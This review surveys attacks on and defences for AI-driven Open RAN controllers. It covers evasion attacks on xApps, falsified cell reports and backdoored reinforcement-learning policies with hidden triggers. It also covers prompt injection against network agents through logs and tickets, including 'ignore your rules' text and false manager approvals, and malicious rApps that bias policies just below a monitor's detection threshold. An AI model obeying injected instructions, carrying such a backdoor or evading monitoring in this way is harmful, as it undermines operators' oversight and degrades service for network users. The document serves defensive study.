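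The two main studies differ on whether distillation or adversarial training is the better defense. In the 2024 study, distillation restored the accuracy of the image detector to 96% and of the KPM detector to 98.3%, while adversarial training barely helped the image detector and only partly helped the KPM detector. In 2025, Gajjar and colleagues found that adversarial training protected the jamming detector better than distillation did, but that their attack got past both defenses.

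The difference probably comes from the attacker's method and from how thoroughly each team trained its model. Gajjar and colleagues believe that copying the victim model defeats distillation, because the attacker can work out the changes on the copy without the information that distillation hides. For adversarial training, Chiejina and colleagues used changes of only one size, while Gajjar and colleagues used seven, turning 1,500 ordinary examples into 10,500 altered ones.

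The later result is the better guide for an operator, since an intruder is more likely to see a model's outputs than to have the model itself. It may overstate how well adversarial training works, because Gajjar and colleagues made the altered examples with the same copy of the model that the attacker used, and a real defender wouldn't know which copy to prepare for. The attack still succeeded, but it had to change the data more. For the power-saving rApp, adversarial training was again the stronger defence overall, but distillation did better against small changes.

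*ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026), a survey of machine learning in these networks, gives two more reasons for caution about adversarial training. A model can fit the attacks in its training data too closely and do worse against new ones, and the method may require too much computing power for radio equipment. The survey recommends combining adversarial training with checks on incoming data.

*Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms* (Kakani, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate defence xApp that performs such checks. It looks for suspicious sequences of data and compares the outputs of several models. On an open-source testbed, a malicious xApp altered KPMs and cut a detection xApp's accuracy from 92% to 16% with one method and to about 10% with another. The defence xApp brought accuracy back to as much as 93% against the second method but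 only 84% against the first, where the detector still made twice as many mistakes as before the attack.

### When a cell sends false reports

Protecting the database does not help if the data were false when they arrived. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) examines a network in which different operators run the cells but one controller steers phones among them. Operators already share a lot of equipment. Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, for example, give each other access to thousands of sites in Germany. The study assumes that an operator is paid for serving another operator's subscribers, so it has a reason to exaggerate how good its own cells are.

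The attacker controls one cell and can change the KPMs it reports. The attacker also knows the network's traffic-steering method, which relies on an xApp that forecasts the service a phone would get from each nearby cell. The attacker trains a substitute for this forecasting model and uses it to find false reports that lead to a forecast of better service. The steering xApp then moves phones to a cell that cannot serve them as well as predicted.

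Aizikovich and colleagues connected O-RAN SC's near-RT RIC software to a simulator with six cells and 50 moving phones. The simulator sent reports to the controller and carried out the handovers that came back. They ran the network with honest reports and then, from the same starting conditions, with false ones:

| Cell | Average phones, honest reports | Average phones, one cell falsifying |
|---|---|---|
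| Falsifying cell | 4.27 | 10.61 |
| Worst-affected neighbour | 14.34 | 8.21 |

The falsifying cell averaged about two and a half times as many phones as before. Aizikovich and colleagues call this "248.5% greater", but the new average is 248.5% of the old one, an increase of 148.5%. When two cells falsified their reports, both gained phones and the same neighbour lost about half of its own.

The experiment shows that false reports can redirect phones through real controller software, but not how much users would suffer, because it counted phones without measuring their speed or connection quality. The financial motive is an assumption, but the method doesn't depend on it. Aizikovich and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromised a cell's supply chain could do the same in a network with a single operator.

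The proposed defence, MARRS, uses autoencoders to learn what each cell's reports normally look like. These models compress data and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on genuine reports makes larger errors when reconstructing unusual ones, so a large error is a warning. MARRS does this in two stages, and the second includes information from the other cells, which helps it distinguish a false report from a change that affects the whole area.

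In the simulated tests, MARRS caught every false report, and about one in 24 of its alarms was mistaken. A simpler anomaly detector also caught every false report, but nearly half of its alarms were mistaken. When MARRS was trained on only the first part of its training data, about one alarm in five was mistaken. Basing the decision on several consecutive time windows removed the false alarms but reduced the number of attacks caught.

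The tests did not include an attacker who tries to mislead both MARRS and the forecasting model. The detector also learns from reports that are presumed genuine, and it was trained on the same simulated layout that the attack used. Conditions in a real network change with new cells, unusual events and the seasons, so the operator would have to keep retraining the detector while keeping false reports out of the training data.

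### False data from the link, phones and jammers

An attacker who does not control a cell may still be able to falsify its reports. Mayhoub and colleagues list spoofing on E2 as one route, alongside compromised E2 nodes. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (2023) covers an early experiment. In Aizikovich and colleagues' account of it, an intruder between the base station and the controller could insert false KPM reports, which the researchers used to attack an xApp that divides capacity between slices. They proposed an autoencoder to detect the false reports. Later work, including MARRS, keeps the basic idea but examines how reports change over time.

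Phones have less direct influence, but according to Aizikovich and colleagues, a 2022 study by Habler and colleagues showed that they can still mislead models. In that study, a phone sent manipulated signals that led models to misjudge whether the phone's readings were abnormal and how good its service was.

A 2024 study by Balakrishnan and colleagues allows a rough comparison between changing data and changing the radio signal. They attacked a learned xApp that decides which cell each phone connects to, and measured the data rate of the worst-served users. According to Aizikovich and colleagues, altering the phones' measurements reduced this rate by up to 50%, and jamming reduced it by up to 25%. Jamming requires only a radio but did less damage, probably because it gives an attacker much less precise control over the measurements than editing them does. Adversarial training made the model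 more robust to both attacks.

In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks Against DRL-Based Resource Allocation in Intelligent O-RAN for V2X*, Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that shares out radio resources for connected vehicles. The model learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a score for the results. As Gajjar and colleagues summarise the work, small changes to the data describing the model's surroundings led to poor allocation and more lost packets. In an earlier study by the same group, false readings of signal power reduced users' data rates. Both studies assumed full knowledge of the model, so they show what a very well-informed attacker could achieve but provide little evidence about what an ordinary hostile phone could do.

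Ergu and Nguyen later produced RADAR, a defence for this type of resource-allocation xApp. It cleans suspicious inputs before the model uses them, retrains the model on attacks, and adds distillation. In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) accept that this makes the model more resilient, but object that RADAR protects only the xApp it is built into. If five xApps receive the same false measurement and only one has RADAR, the other four remain exposed. They propose checking measurements for the whole controller as they arrive.

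*RAN-Aware Adversarial Training for Robust Near-RT RIC Handover Control* (Chakma and Choi, 2026) applies adversarial training to a handover xApp that reads signal strength, channel quality and movement. The paper concentrates on physically plausible attacks. This restriction makes sense for attacks from outside, because a phone or a jammer can produce only some combinations of readings, but an app that edits the database does not face the same limit.

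Hardening trains a model to give the same answer when its input changes slightly, so it cannot protect against a measurement that is far from the truth. If a cell that is 90% full reports a load of 20%, even a perfectly robust model would send phones to it, because that is the right decision for a cell at 20% load. Only a comparison with other evidence, such as the neighbours' reports or what happens after the phones arrive, can reveal the error.

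### Which attacks would access controls stop?

Most of the inside attacks depend on a permission that a well-run controller would refuse. The outside attacks mostly do not.

| Attack | Access it assumes | If access controls work |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious xApp, 2024 | The victim's model, and write access to its inputs | Fails |
| Malicious xApp or rApp, Gajjar and colleagues | Read access to inputs and answers, and write access to inputs | Fails, unless the app's job includes writing those data |
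| Intruder on E2 | Ability to change messages in transit | Fails if IPsec is on |
| Falsifying cell | Control of a genuine cell, and knowledge of the steering method | Still works |
| Hostile phone or jammer | A radio within range | Still works |

Write access is the most important permission. If only the collecting xApp can write measurements, a malicious xApp can still read the jamming detector's inputs and copy its model, but it cannot change those inputs. The operator could also stop the 2024 attack by blocking other apps' access to the model's files.

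Removing read access is harder, because honest apps need the same measurements. Two energy-saving apps from competing suppliers would both have good reason to see the load on every cell. An operator could more easily hide each app's decisions from the others, which would make a model harder to copy, but traffic steering depends on one xApp using another's predictions. Gajjar and colleagues also warn that outside companies receiving analytics from the near-RT RIC might use them to train a copy, though they did not test this.

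Some apps need write access. Gajjar and colleagues give the example of an rApp that gathers performance figures and prepares them for other rApps. If its supplier is malicious, it can alter the figures without exceeding its permissions. Like the falsifying cell, this rApp is an authorised source, and the apps that depend on it have no other copy of the data to check it against.

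## Can a model obey a hidden trigger or an injected instruction?

Besides feeding a model false measurements, an attacker can plant a backdoor in it during training and trigger it later. On an emulated Open RAN network, one such backdoor cut a phone's download speed by 87%. Language-model agents that read logs or support tickets have a related weakness, since they may follow instructions an attacker has written into them. Researchers have demonstrated this on simulated network tasks. The two guarded O-RAN agents described below have not been tested in the same way.

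### How a trained policy hides a backdoor

An xApp that uses reinforcement learning repeats one kind of decision. At each step it reads the network's state, a list of recent KPMs, and picks an action, such as how much spectrum each slice gets. During training it receives a reward for the result. Training gradually produces a policy, written π, that links states to actions and earns as much reward as possible over time:

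*V* = E[ Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, π(*s*ₜ)) ]

Here *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *R* is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over possible sequences of events. No programmer writes the rule that links a state to an action, so an operator cannot find a bad rule by reading the code.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger pattern to some of the training states and rewards a harmful action whenever the pattern appears. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, describe the result as two policies in one:

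π(*s*) = π_good(*s*) without the trigger, and π_bad(*s*) with it

An acceptance test on ordinary network states measures only the good policy that a backdoored model follows when its trigger is absent, and testing every possible state is impractical. Chen and colleagues add that a trigger can span tens or hundreds of steps, so no single state has to look unusual.

### From the slow loop to the fast one

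O-RAN's rules require developers to train a model offline before an operator deploys it, so that subscribers are not exposed to a half-trained model's trial and error. This prevents outages, but it also means that the near-RT RIC receives a finished policy. If a dishonest supplier or corrupted records in the SMO introduced a fault during training, the near-RT RIC receives that fault with the policy, even if the package has a valid signature.

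The backdoor has no effect unless the attacker also delivers the trigger to the xApp through the fast loop, for example by altering reports on E2 or values in the shared data layer. The access controls that limit evasion would therefore block some triggers too. The trigger can arrive months after the backdoor is planted, and engineers who investigate the failure would find the same software they approved.

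A model trained on clean data can still have a backdoor. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, by Vyas, Caron and colleagues, examines backdoors that enter through a component of the training system or after training. An operator therefore has to protect the model at every stage from training to deployment on the near-RT RIC.

### A backdoored xApp on a live test network

In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) took the role of a dishonest supplier. Their xApp chooses one of 21 ways to divide 50 blocks of spectrum among three slices. They trained it on a public dataset with 73 hours of measurements from seven emulated base stations, and planted a backdoor that would leave the broadband slice with only 3 blocks.

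Lacava and colleagues tried two published backdoor methods. TrojDRL, from 2019, changes the training reward by a fixed amount, and its trigger produced the intended action less than 1% of the time. SleeperNets, from 2024, adjusts the rewards after each training episode and reached about 91% in its best configurations. In other configurations, including those where the attacker poisoned the largest share of the data, it reached only 1% to 3%. One explanation they offer is that the policy had learned to choose the harmful action all the time. Ordinary testing would expose such an xApp, and no operator would deploy it.

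For the live test, they ran the xApp on an O-RAN-compliant near-RT RIC in Colosseum, an emulator where real radios transmit over simulated channels. When they sent the trigger, the phone's slice dropped from about 30 blocks to 3, and the phone's download speed fell by 87% on average. The speed briefly recovered at times because about one trigger in eleven failed.

The paper calls this a fall in network performance, but the 87% is the drop in throughput for one phone on one base station. A drop that large would be hard to miss, and the experiment does not show whether a backdoor with a milder effect would work as reliably.

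Triggers with plausible values worked about as well as triggers with impossible ones, so a filter that rejects impossible measurements would not stop an attacker who uses plausible ones. However, the study assumed an attacker who fully controls training and can alter live measurements. Lacava and colleagues excluded an attacker who can change the data but not the model, arguing that offline training makes such an attack unlikely in O-RAN.

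### ORAN-DEFEND: cleaning the measurements

In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who may already have a backdoored xApp and can neither inspect nor retrain it. Their defence cleans the measurements before they reach the xApp.

They tested it on recorded data from Colosseum. The xApp reads eight measurements, including bitrate, error rate and signal strength, from each of the last 20 steps, for a total of 160 numbers. It then either maintains service or degrades it.

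Cleaning is possible because network measurements tend to move together. When a phone's signal weakens, its error rate usually rises and its bitrate falls. Normal states therefore vary mainly along a few combined directions, of which Uddin and colleagues kept 20. They calculate these directions from clean data, which an operator could gather in a test cell before the xApp goes live. At each step the defence rebuilds the state from those directions alone:

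*ŝ* = *μ* + *UU*ᵀ(*s* − *μ*)

Here *s* is the state as reported, *μ* is the average clean state, and *U* holds the 20 directions. The xApp receives *ŝ* in place of *s*. The distance ‖*s* − *ŝ*‖ measures how much the rebuilding removed, and a large distance raises an alarm. The rebuilding deletes a trigger that combines measurements in a way normal traffic does not, but a trigger that follows the normal directions still reaches the xApp.

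Uddin and colleagues tried both cases on four types of backdoor. "Recovery" is the share of the lost performance that the defence restored.

| Backdoor | What the attacker corrupts in training | Recovery, trigger kept outside normal directions | Recovery, trigger not restricted | Relative size of the unrestricted trigger's outside part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | States and rewards as the model learns | 100% | 0% | 36% |
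| Q-Incept | The store of past experience, by adding invented entries | 100% | 0.1% | 45% |
| SleeperNets | Rewards, after each episode | 100% | 22% | 67% |
| BadRL | Only the steps where the choice of action matters most | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

The alarm followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.98 to 1.00 when the trigger stayed outside the normal directions. For the three backdoors the defence failed to clean, it scored 0.52 to 0.62.

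The headline figure of 100% therefore applies to attackers whom the researchers confined to the directions that the defence deletes. An attacker who knew about the defence would have good reason to avoid those directions. For this reason, *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft et al., 2025) concentrates on triggers that lie within a model's normal data and treats them as the greater threat.

Uddin and colleagues did much better with a more flexible filter, an autoencoder trained on clean data, which recovered between 95% and 100% of the lost performance for all four unrestricted triggers. They also built a classifier that perfectly distinguished triggered states from clean ones, but this kind of classifier learns from examples of the attack, which an operator would not normally have.

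Both filters depend on clean data. When attack data made up 10% of the records used to calculate the normal directions, recovery from the unrestricted BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero.

The defence's effect on normal performance is still unknown, because the study includes no run of the defence without an attacker. With triggers outside the normal directions, the cleaned xApp came within 0.05 of its normal score, which suggests the effect is small. But maintaining service is always the right action in this task, so the defence could discard useful information without lowering the score. An xApp that must choose among 21 spectrum allocations would be a much better test.

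Uddin and colleagues set their defence's alarm threshold at a level that 1% of clean states exceed. At one decision per second, each xApp would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. The team had not yet run the defence on a live controller.

### Searching for the trigger before deployment

Chen and colleagues check for backdoors before an xApp goes live by running its policy in a simulator. They search through sequences of actions by an imagined adversary, focusing on those that make the policy perform badly. The search requires neither clean data nor access to the model's internals. In simulated O-RAN cases with stealthy triggers, the method raised the detection rate by more than 61.4 percentage points.

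The simulator must be realistic enough to reproduce the conditions that set off the backdoor. Even then, a search that finds nothing does not prove the policy has no backdoor. Neutralising a known trigger can also be harder than finding it. In a simulated contest between humanoid robots, the method detected backdoors more than 99% of the time, but its countermeasures raised the backdoored robot's win rate only from 35% to 53%.

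### Poisoning through shared data

There is less evidence about attackers who can reach only the data. Mayhoub and colleagues warn that a large group of hijacked phones could report false measurements to the models in both controllers. They cite a proposed defence in which two xApps assess the risk from each phone and detect misbehaviour, while an rApp manages the response.

Federated training gives outsiders more direct influence because participants send in changes to the model. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* warns that a malicious participant could send changes that corrupt the shared model. The coordinator that combines the changes never receives the participants' data, so it cannot check the records behind a suspicious change. This risk is inferred from how federated training works, not from an Open RAN test. The survey suggests a tamper-proof ledger of contributions, which would help an operator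 trace a bad change but not detect it.

### Why an agent can mistake data for instructions

Unlike a numerical xApp, which accepts a fixed list of numbers, a language-model agent accepts text. The operator's request, the agent's standing rules and the evidence it must examine all reach the model as one sequence of words. The model has learned to follow instructions in ordinary language, so it may follow one that appears in the evidence, and nothing in this format reliably prevents that. Security researchers call planting such an instruction indirect prompt injection.

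Logs can easily carry injected instructions to a model. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of language models that assist security teams, points out that security logs record what attackers do, so attackers write some of the text in them. *LogJack* (2026), which tests eight models on instructions hidden in cloud logs, notes that when a user's input causes an error, the application typically copies that input into the log. Tickets and supplier notices also contain text from people outside the operator's control.

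Agents are gaining authority over the controllers. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that decide which xApps should serve each of an operator's goals. They were tested on a benchmark with 17 xApps and 19 goals, then on a live radio network. One agent reads the written goals and descriptions of the available xApps, and a second diagnoses failures. A misled agent could choose the wrong xApps for the near-real-time controller without sending any radio commands itself.

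### What has been demonstrated

The most direct measurements come from Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*. They gave three language models routine network tasks, along with a ticket, alert, log or chat message that might contain hostile text. Each model then chose one tool, such as one for fetching logs, reading the network's layout or changing a configuration. Some hostile texts were blunt instructions to ignore the model's rules. Others were more plausible, such as a false claim that a manager had already approved the change.

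| Defence | Unsafe actions, blunt text | Unsafe actions, plausible text | Useful action on genuinely approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 13.5% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Warning repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | Not tested |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| Second model call to judge the action | 5.0% | 15.0% | Not tested |
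| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against the approval record | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Warnings helped, but how much depended on the model. With the basic warning, Llama 3.1 took an unsafe action in 3.75% of attacks and Qwen 2.5 in 63.75%. The ban on configuration changes prevented every unsafe change but did not stop the models from reading confidential details of the network's layout. Attacks aimed at those details succeeded every time, as they did with no defence.

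Before a configuration change runs, ordinary software outside the model checks a separate record for an approval that matches the tool, device, change and time window. None of the 240 attacks caused an unsafe action, largely because this design requires a valid approval, which none of them had, and the attacker could not edit the record. The result shows that the check was implemented correctly and that an operator can use it without blocking legitimate work. The check would fail if an attacker could forge the record.

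The percentages are a poor guide to current agents. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The benchmark used synthetic texts and imitation tools. Each test ended after one action, so it did not cover hostile text that an agent comes across later in a longer task. The benchmark covered general network operations, not O-RAN controllers or A1 policies.

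*Poisoning the Watchtower* tested GPT-4o mini, another small model from 2024, and found it substantially more vulnerable when summarising logs than when classifying them or recommending a remedy. Blunt commands to override the model's instructions did not work. This differs from the results in *NetInjectBench* and suggests that success rates do not carry over well between models and tasks.

### What remains a warning

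The position paper *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) proposes language models as coordinators in both RICs, but warns that a phone's crash report or a system log could carry injected instructions to them. It illustrates this attack with a diagram but does not test it. The paper's only experiment measures how much text an agent has to process when it checks network logs.

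Gajjar and Shah also argue that a shared protocol that agents use to exchange information could spread an injected instruction from the radio network to the rest of the operator's systems. They favour agents, but conclude that without provable limits on what the models can do, the design will "remain too vulnerable for real-world deployment".

Surveys agree on the risk but add little evidence specific to O-RAN. *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) lists hostile prompts, including attempts to extract network layouts or customer records, among the most prominent threats to language models in telecoms. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier surveys of agent security had little connection to telecom architectures.

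### Limiting what an agent can do

Since no prompt reliably separates data from instructions, developers have also restricted what happens after the model answers. In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (Ngo, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), the model can only propose changes. The rApp collects a batch of network events, and the model can then request specific logs or settings through restricted tools, for up to about five rounds. If it recommends a new setting, a person must approve it before separate software applies it over O1.

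The researchers tested the rApp on a real 5G network with two cells and a robot dog that sent live video as it walked between them. They deliberately chose bad handover settings, which made the robot's connection jump back and forth. The rApp identified the problem and proposed new settings, and the video became steadier after an operator approved them. The researchers compared one run without the rApp to one run with it. The experiment shows that an operator can work with the approval step, but neither run included hostile text, so it did not test whether the step would stop an attack.

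An operator may approve a harmful change if the model's explanation is wrong. The model writes that explanation from the same logs an attacker may have altered, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* found summarising the easiest task to corrupt. Operators should therefore be able to check the original measurements before approving a change.

*MobiLLM* (Wen, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses a different restriction in a system that responds to network attacks. One agent analyses the alert, another matches it to a public catalogue of mobile-network attacks, and a third plans the response. The planner can only choose a function that people have written in advance and supply its values, and fixed code carries out the steps. Other software rejects malformed answers, and a person must approve configuration changes. If no function fits, the system passes the problem to a person.

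Wen and colleagues tested MobiLLM on ten examples of five attack types, running each example five times. The system included the correct attack technique in its top three matches 94% of the time, but called the correct tool only 64% of the time. In one case it recognised an attack that takes place before a phone and the network have authenticated each other, then proposed a protection that starts only afterwards. A list of permitted functions does not prevent this kind of mistake, because a permitted function can still be the wrong one. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such errors. The tests did not cover attacks on MobiLLM itself, and Wen and colleagues left defences against prompt injection and backdoors to future work.

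Both systems operate at the pace of the non-RT RIC, where a person has time to read a proposal. Gajjar and Shah would also place small language models in the near-RT RIC to adjust the goals and limits of its other models. No one could approve each of those changes within a second. Gajjar and Shah suggest using software to check every proposal against formal rules and 3GPP standards, and trying it first in a simulated copy of the network, but they did not build or test these checks.

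## What harm can an app do with commands that look valid?

An app can slow down a slice, or make its service fluctuate, using only commands that pass the controllers' checks. In an emulated test, an rApp biased its A1 policies by 10% of their normal range, and a monitor that examined 50 policies at a time would on average have missed it. Apps can also do similar damage by accident. When two xApps with opposite goals ran together on a test network, throughput fell by about half.

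### Why a valid policy can be harmful

A controller can check a policy's format and range by reading the policy alone. To check whether the policy helps the network, it would also need information about each slice's traffic, the operator's goals, and what the other apps are doing. For example, a policy that gives most of a cell's capacity to video may be right during a football match and wrong an hour later.

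For example, Riggio notes that the open-source non-RT RIC would accept a policy that cuts a slice's guaranteed download rate by a quarter, if the new rate is within the declared limits. An operator could set tighter limits, but legitimate apps need some freedom to respond to crowds and equipment faults, and a malicious app can use the same freedom.

He also describes a hypothetical attack that uses this freedom. After the operator approves a slice-management rApp, hidden code in the app gradually moves capacity from the operator's most profitable business slice to ordinary consumers. When business customers notice slow service some weeks later, the operator starts planning new capacity instead of looking for an attacker. The attacker doesn't need to read or alter messages on the A1 link.

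Riggio also lists blunter methods, such as flooding the controller with policies, sending contradictory ones, or making the control loops swing back and forth. These would do more visible damage, so staff would be more likely to investigate.

### How much bias can a monitor detect?

Riggio tested the quieter method on O-RAN SC's non-RT RIC software, using a traffic emulator instead of a live network. One rApp balanced load without tampering, while another added a bias to the service-quality settings in its A1 policies. He tested five levels of bias, from 0% to 20% of each setting's nominal range, and measured how far the second rApp's policies diverged from the first rApp's over 50, 100 and 200 consecutive policy cycles.

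His measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two apps choose each value equally often. It grows as one app's common choices become rare in the other's output. Riggio calculated it separately for five settings, including a slice's priority, guaranteed speeds and permitted delay, and took the average:

*D* = (1/5) Σₖ ∫ *p*ₖ(*x*) log₂ [ *p*ₖ(*x*) / *q*ₖ(*x*) ] d*x*

Here *p*ₖ(*x*) is how often the biased app gave setting *k* the value *x*, and *q*ₖ(*x*) is how often the honest app did. The divergence is measured in bits. For example, if an honest app favours a certain slice in half of its policies, the divergence is 0.03 bits for a biased app that favours it in 60% and 0.28 bits for one that favours it in 80%.

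Riggio set the alarm at 0.10 bits, a level that unbiased policies exceeded less than 1% of the time.

| Bias | Divergence over 50 cycles | Divergence over 200 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 0.05 bits | Below 0.05 bits |
| 10% | 0.09 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 15% or more | Above 0.5 bits | Above 0.5 bits |

The figure of 0.31 bits conflicts with another claim in the same article. Riggio writes that bias below about 12% is indistinguishable from normal variation at any window size, yet that figure is three times his alarm level. His results support his narrower claim that a 10% bias escapes detection unless the operator keeps a long enough history. At one policy per second, 200 cycles take 3.3 minutes.

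The rise from 0.09 to 0.31 is hard to explain. If an app's bias stays constant, watching it for longer should make the estimate more precise, but not three times larger. Riggio presents the rise as better detectability and does not give a reason for it. He also reports average divergences, not the share of windows that would have raised an alarm. The 50-cycle average of 0.09 is close to the threshold of 0.10, so some of those windows probably crossed it.

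The experiment measured how visible a bias is, but not how much harm it does. It used no radio equipment and did not measure users' service, so it cannot show whether a 5% bias would noticeably slow a slice. Riggio expects a bias of 15% or more to have a significant effect before anyone detects it, but this too is a judgement. He compared one honest app with one biased app, and advises operators to recalibrate his thresholds for their own networks.

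Detection would also be harder in a live network. An unbiased app changes its policies when a cell fails or a festival begins, and a monitor could wrongly flag the change as bias. The monitor also needs a record of the app's unbiased behaviour for comparison, and no such record exists if the app is biased from its first day. Riggio adds that his average treats the five settings separately, so it would miss a bias that appears only in how an app combines them.

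Few other experiments exist to compare with this one. Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, linked the threats in O-RAN's specifications to published attacks and defences. They found dozens of listed threats to the SMO, which contains the non-RT RIC, but little or no experimental work on it in the papers they collected.

### Sending traffic down a path that does not exist

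An app that isn't malicious can also send valid but harmful commands if it has false data about the network. Soltani, Shojafar and colleagues described such an attack in their 2023 paper *Poisoning Bearer Context Migration in O-RAN 5G Network*. A "bearer" is the channel that carries a phone's traffic, and the network sometimes has to move it from one central unit's traffic-handling part to another. The near-RT RIC can trigger this move.

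The attacker controls two computers connected to the network's equipment, such as servers that run services close to users, and uses them to make a distributed unit appear to have a direct link to a distant central unit. The controller accepts this false link as real, and a routing xApp requests that traffic use it because it appears to be a shorter path. The central unit then closes the working channel and opens one over the nonexistent link, so the users' data are lost.

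In the simulation, two phones had been receiving about 10 megabits per second and sending about 8. Both rates fell to almost zero, and packet loss reached 100%. Soltani and colleagues also calculated that one false link could increase the volume of control messages about tenfold, and ten false links about fiftyfold, but they did not measure these increases.

The attacker did not need to compromise the controller, an app or a base station. The xApp correctly chose the shortest path on its map, and the central unit correctly carried out an authentic command. According to Soltani and colleagues, authenticating messages would not help, because the attacker passes on genuine ones. A monitoring system would report the loss of service, but engineers would still have to find the cause.

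The result depends on a design in which the near-RT RIC maps the links between units and an xApp chooses routes. The team used general-purpose network simulation software because the open-source radio software of the time could not run the distributed and central units separately. The test therefore shows that the logic of such a design is vulnerable, but not that any O-RAN controller in use today would fail in the same way.

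### When honest apps work against each other

Apps from different suppliers can also harm service when all of them are honest and have accurate data. The O-RAN ALLIANCE sorts these conflicts into three types:

- In a **direct conflict**, two apps set the same parameter to different values. For example, one raises a cell's transmit power to extend coverage and the other lowers it to save energy.
- In an **indirect conflict**, two apps change different parameters that affect the same result. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, give the example of one app tilting an antenna while another changes the signal level at which phones switch cells. Both move the boundary between cells.
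- In an **implicit conflict**, two apps pursue different goals with different parameters, but a hidden dependence lets one upset the other.

Indirect and implicit conflicts are hard to tell apart, and Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, consider the official definitions unclear. In their own example of an implicit conflict, a load-balancing app makes a neighbouring cell more attractive to phones, while an energy-saving app reduces that cell's power because it has no information that more phones are coming.

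Two decisions that are sensible separately can have a bad result together. Suppose cells A and B can each serve 60 phones well, but B can serve only 30 at reduced power. A has 80 phones and B has 20.

| Apps running | Phones in cell A | Phones in cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80, with room for 60 | 20, with room for 60 |
| Load balancing only | 60, with room for 60 | 40, with room for 60 |
| Energy saving only | 80, with room for 60 | 20, with room for 30 |
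| Both | 60, with room for 60 | 40, with room for 30 |

Load balancing alone fixes the overload in A, and energy saving alone does no harm in B. With both apps running, the two cells have room for 90 phones but must serve 100, so at least one cell is overloaded however the phones are divided. If the load balancer sends phones back to A, it overloads A again.

In 2024, the O-RAN ALLIANCE published a technical report on conflicts between xApps, but Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) noted in *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* that no standard method existed for detecting or resolving them. Researchers have tried testing apps before deployment and intervening while the apps run.

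### Predicting conflicts before deployment

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) tests each app in a sandbox, a copy of the network where mistakes do no harm. It records how the app sets each parameter and how the KPMs change under different conditions, such as light and heavy traffic. It then draws a map linking each app to the parameters it controls and each parameter to the KPMs it affects. If two apps are linked to the same parameter or KPM, they may conflict.

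To estimate how serious the conflict is, PACIFISTA compares the two apps' records. For each app, *F*(*x*) is the share of the time that a setting or KPM was at or below the value *x*. The distance between the apps is

*d* = √[ (1/*L*) ∫ |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)| d*x* ]

where *L* is the width of the range of values. If one app always gives a slice 10 blocks of spectrum and another always gives it 12, their distance over a range of 50 blocks is 0.2. If the second app always gives it 40 blocks, the distance is 0.77. PACIFISTA averages the distances for the KPMs that matter to the operator and compares the result with a limit the operator has set. The evaluation takes about 20 seconds, not counting the sandbox tests.

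The researchers tested this on Colosseum, the radio emulator, with one base station, six phones and three slices. In their opening example, an xApp designed to maximise throughput and another designed to save energy kept overwriting each other's allocations. Neither met its goal, because throughput was about 50% lower than with the throughput app alone, and the network used more spectrum than with the energy-saving app alone. Elsewhere they report losses of up to 30% for apps with conflicting goals and 16% for apps with similar ones.

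The two apps in the opening example were simple stand-ins. Each chose random allocations around a fixed average four times a second, without reacting to the network. The 50% loss shows what can happen when two apps repeatedly overwrite each other, but an energy-saving app that responds to demand might do less damage.

The results also show that disagreement is not always harmful. Two of the stand-in apps gave the broadband slice very different amounts of spectrum (a distance of 0.81), so its throughput also differed considerably. The same two apps disagreed about the low-latency slice, but the amount of data waiting there hardly changed (a distance of 0.01) because the slice had so little traffic that even the smaller allocation was enough. An operator that banned every pair of apps with a shared parameter would therefore lose some combinations that work well.

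### Resolving conflicts while apps run

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested a simple rule on a network with real radio signals and three phones. One xApp favoured a priority slice, and the other divided spectrum evenly between two slices. Each sent new settings every 10 seconds. With one phone in each slice, their formulas gave the same answer. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first xApp's formula gave that slice 58% of the spectrum and the second's gave it 50%.

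This small difference was enough to disturb the network. In one run, a phone's download speed swung between roughly 10 and 24 megabits per second. The researchers then added software to the near-RT RIC that compared the two xApps' commands and rejected the even-split app's commands whenever they conflicted with the other's. Across ten runs with the software and ten without it, the average variation in download speed fell by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. Average speed rose by 6%, but this is small compared with the differences between individual runs, so it isn't clear that the software made service faster.

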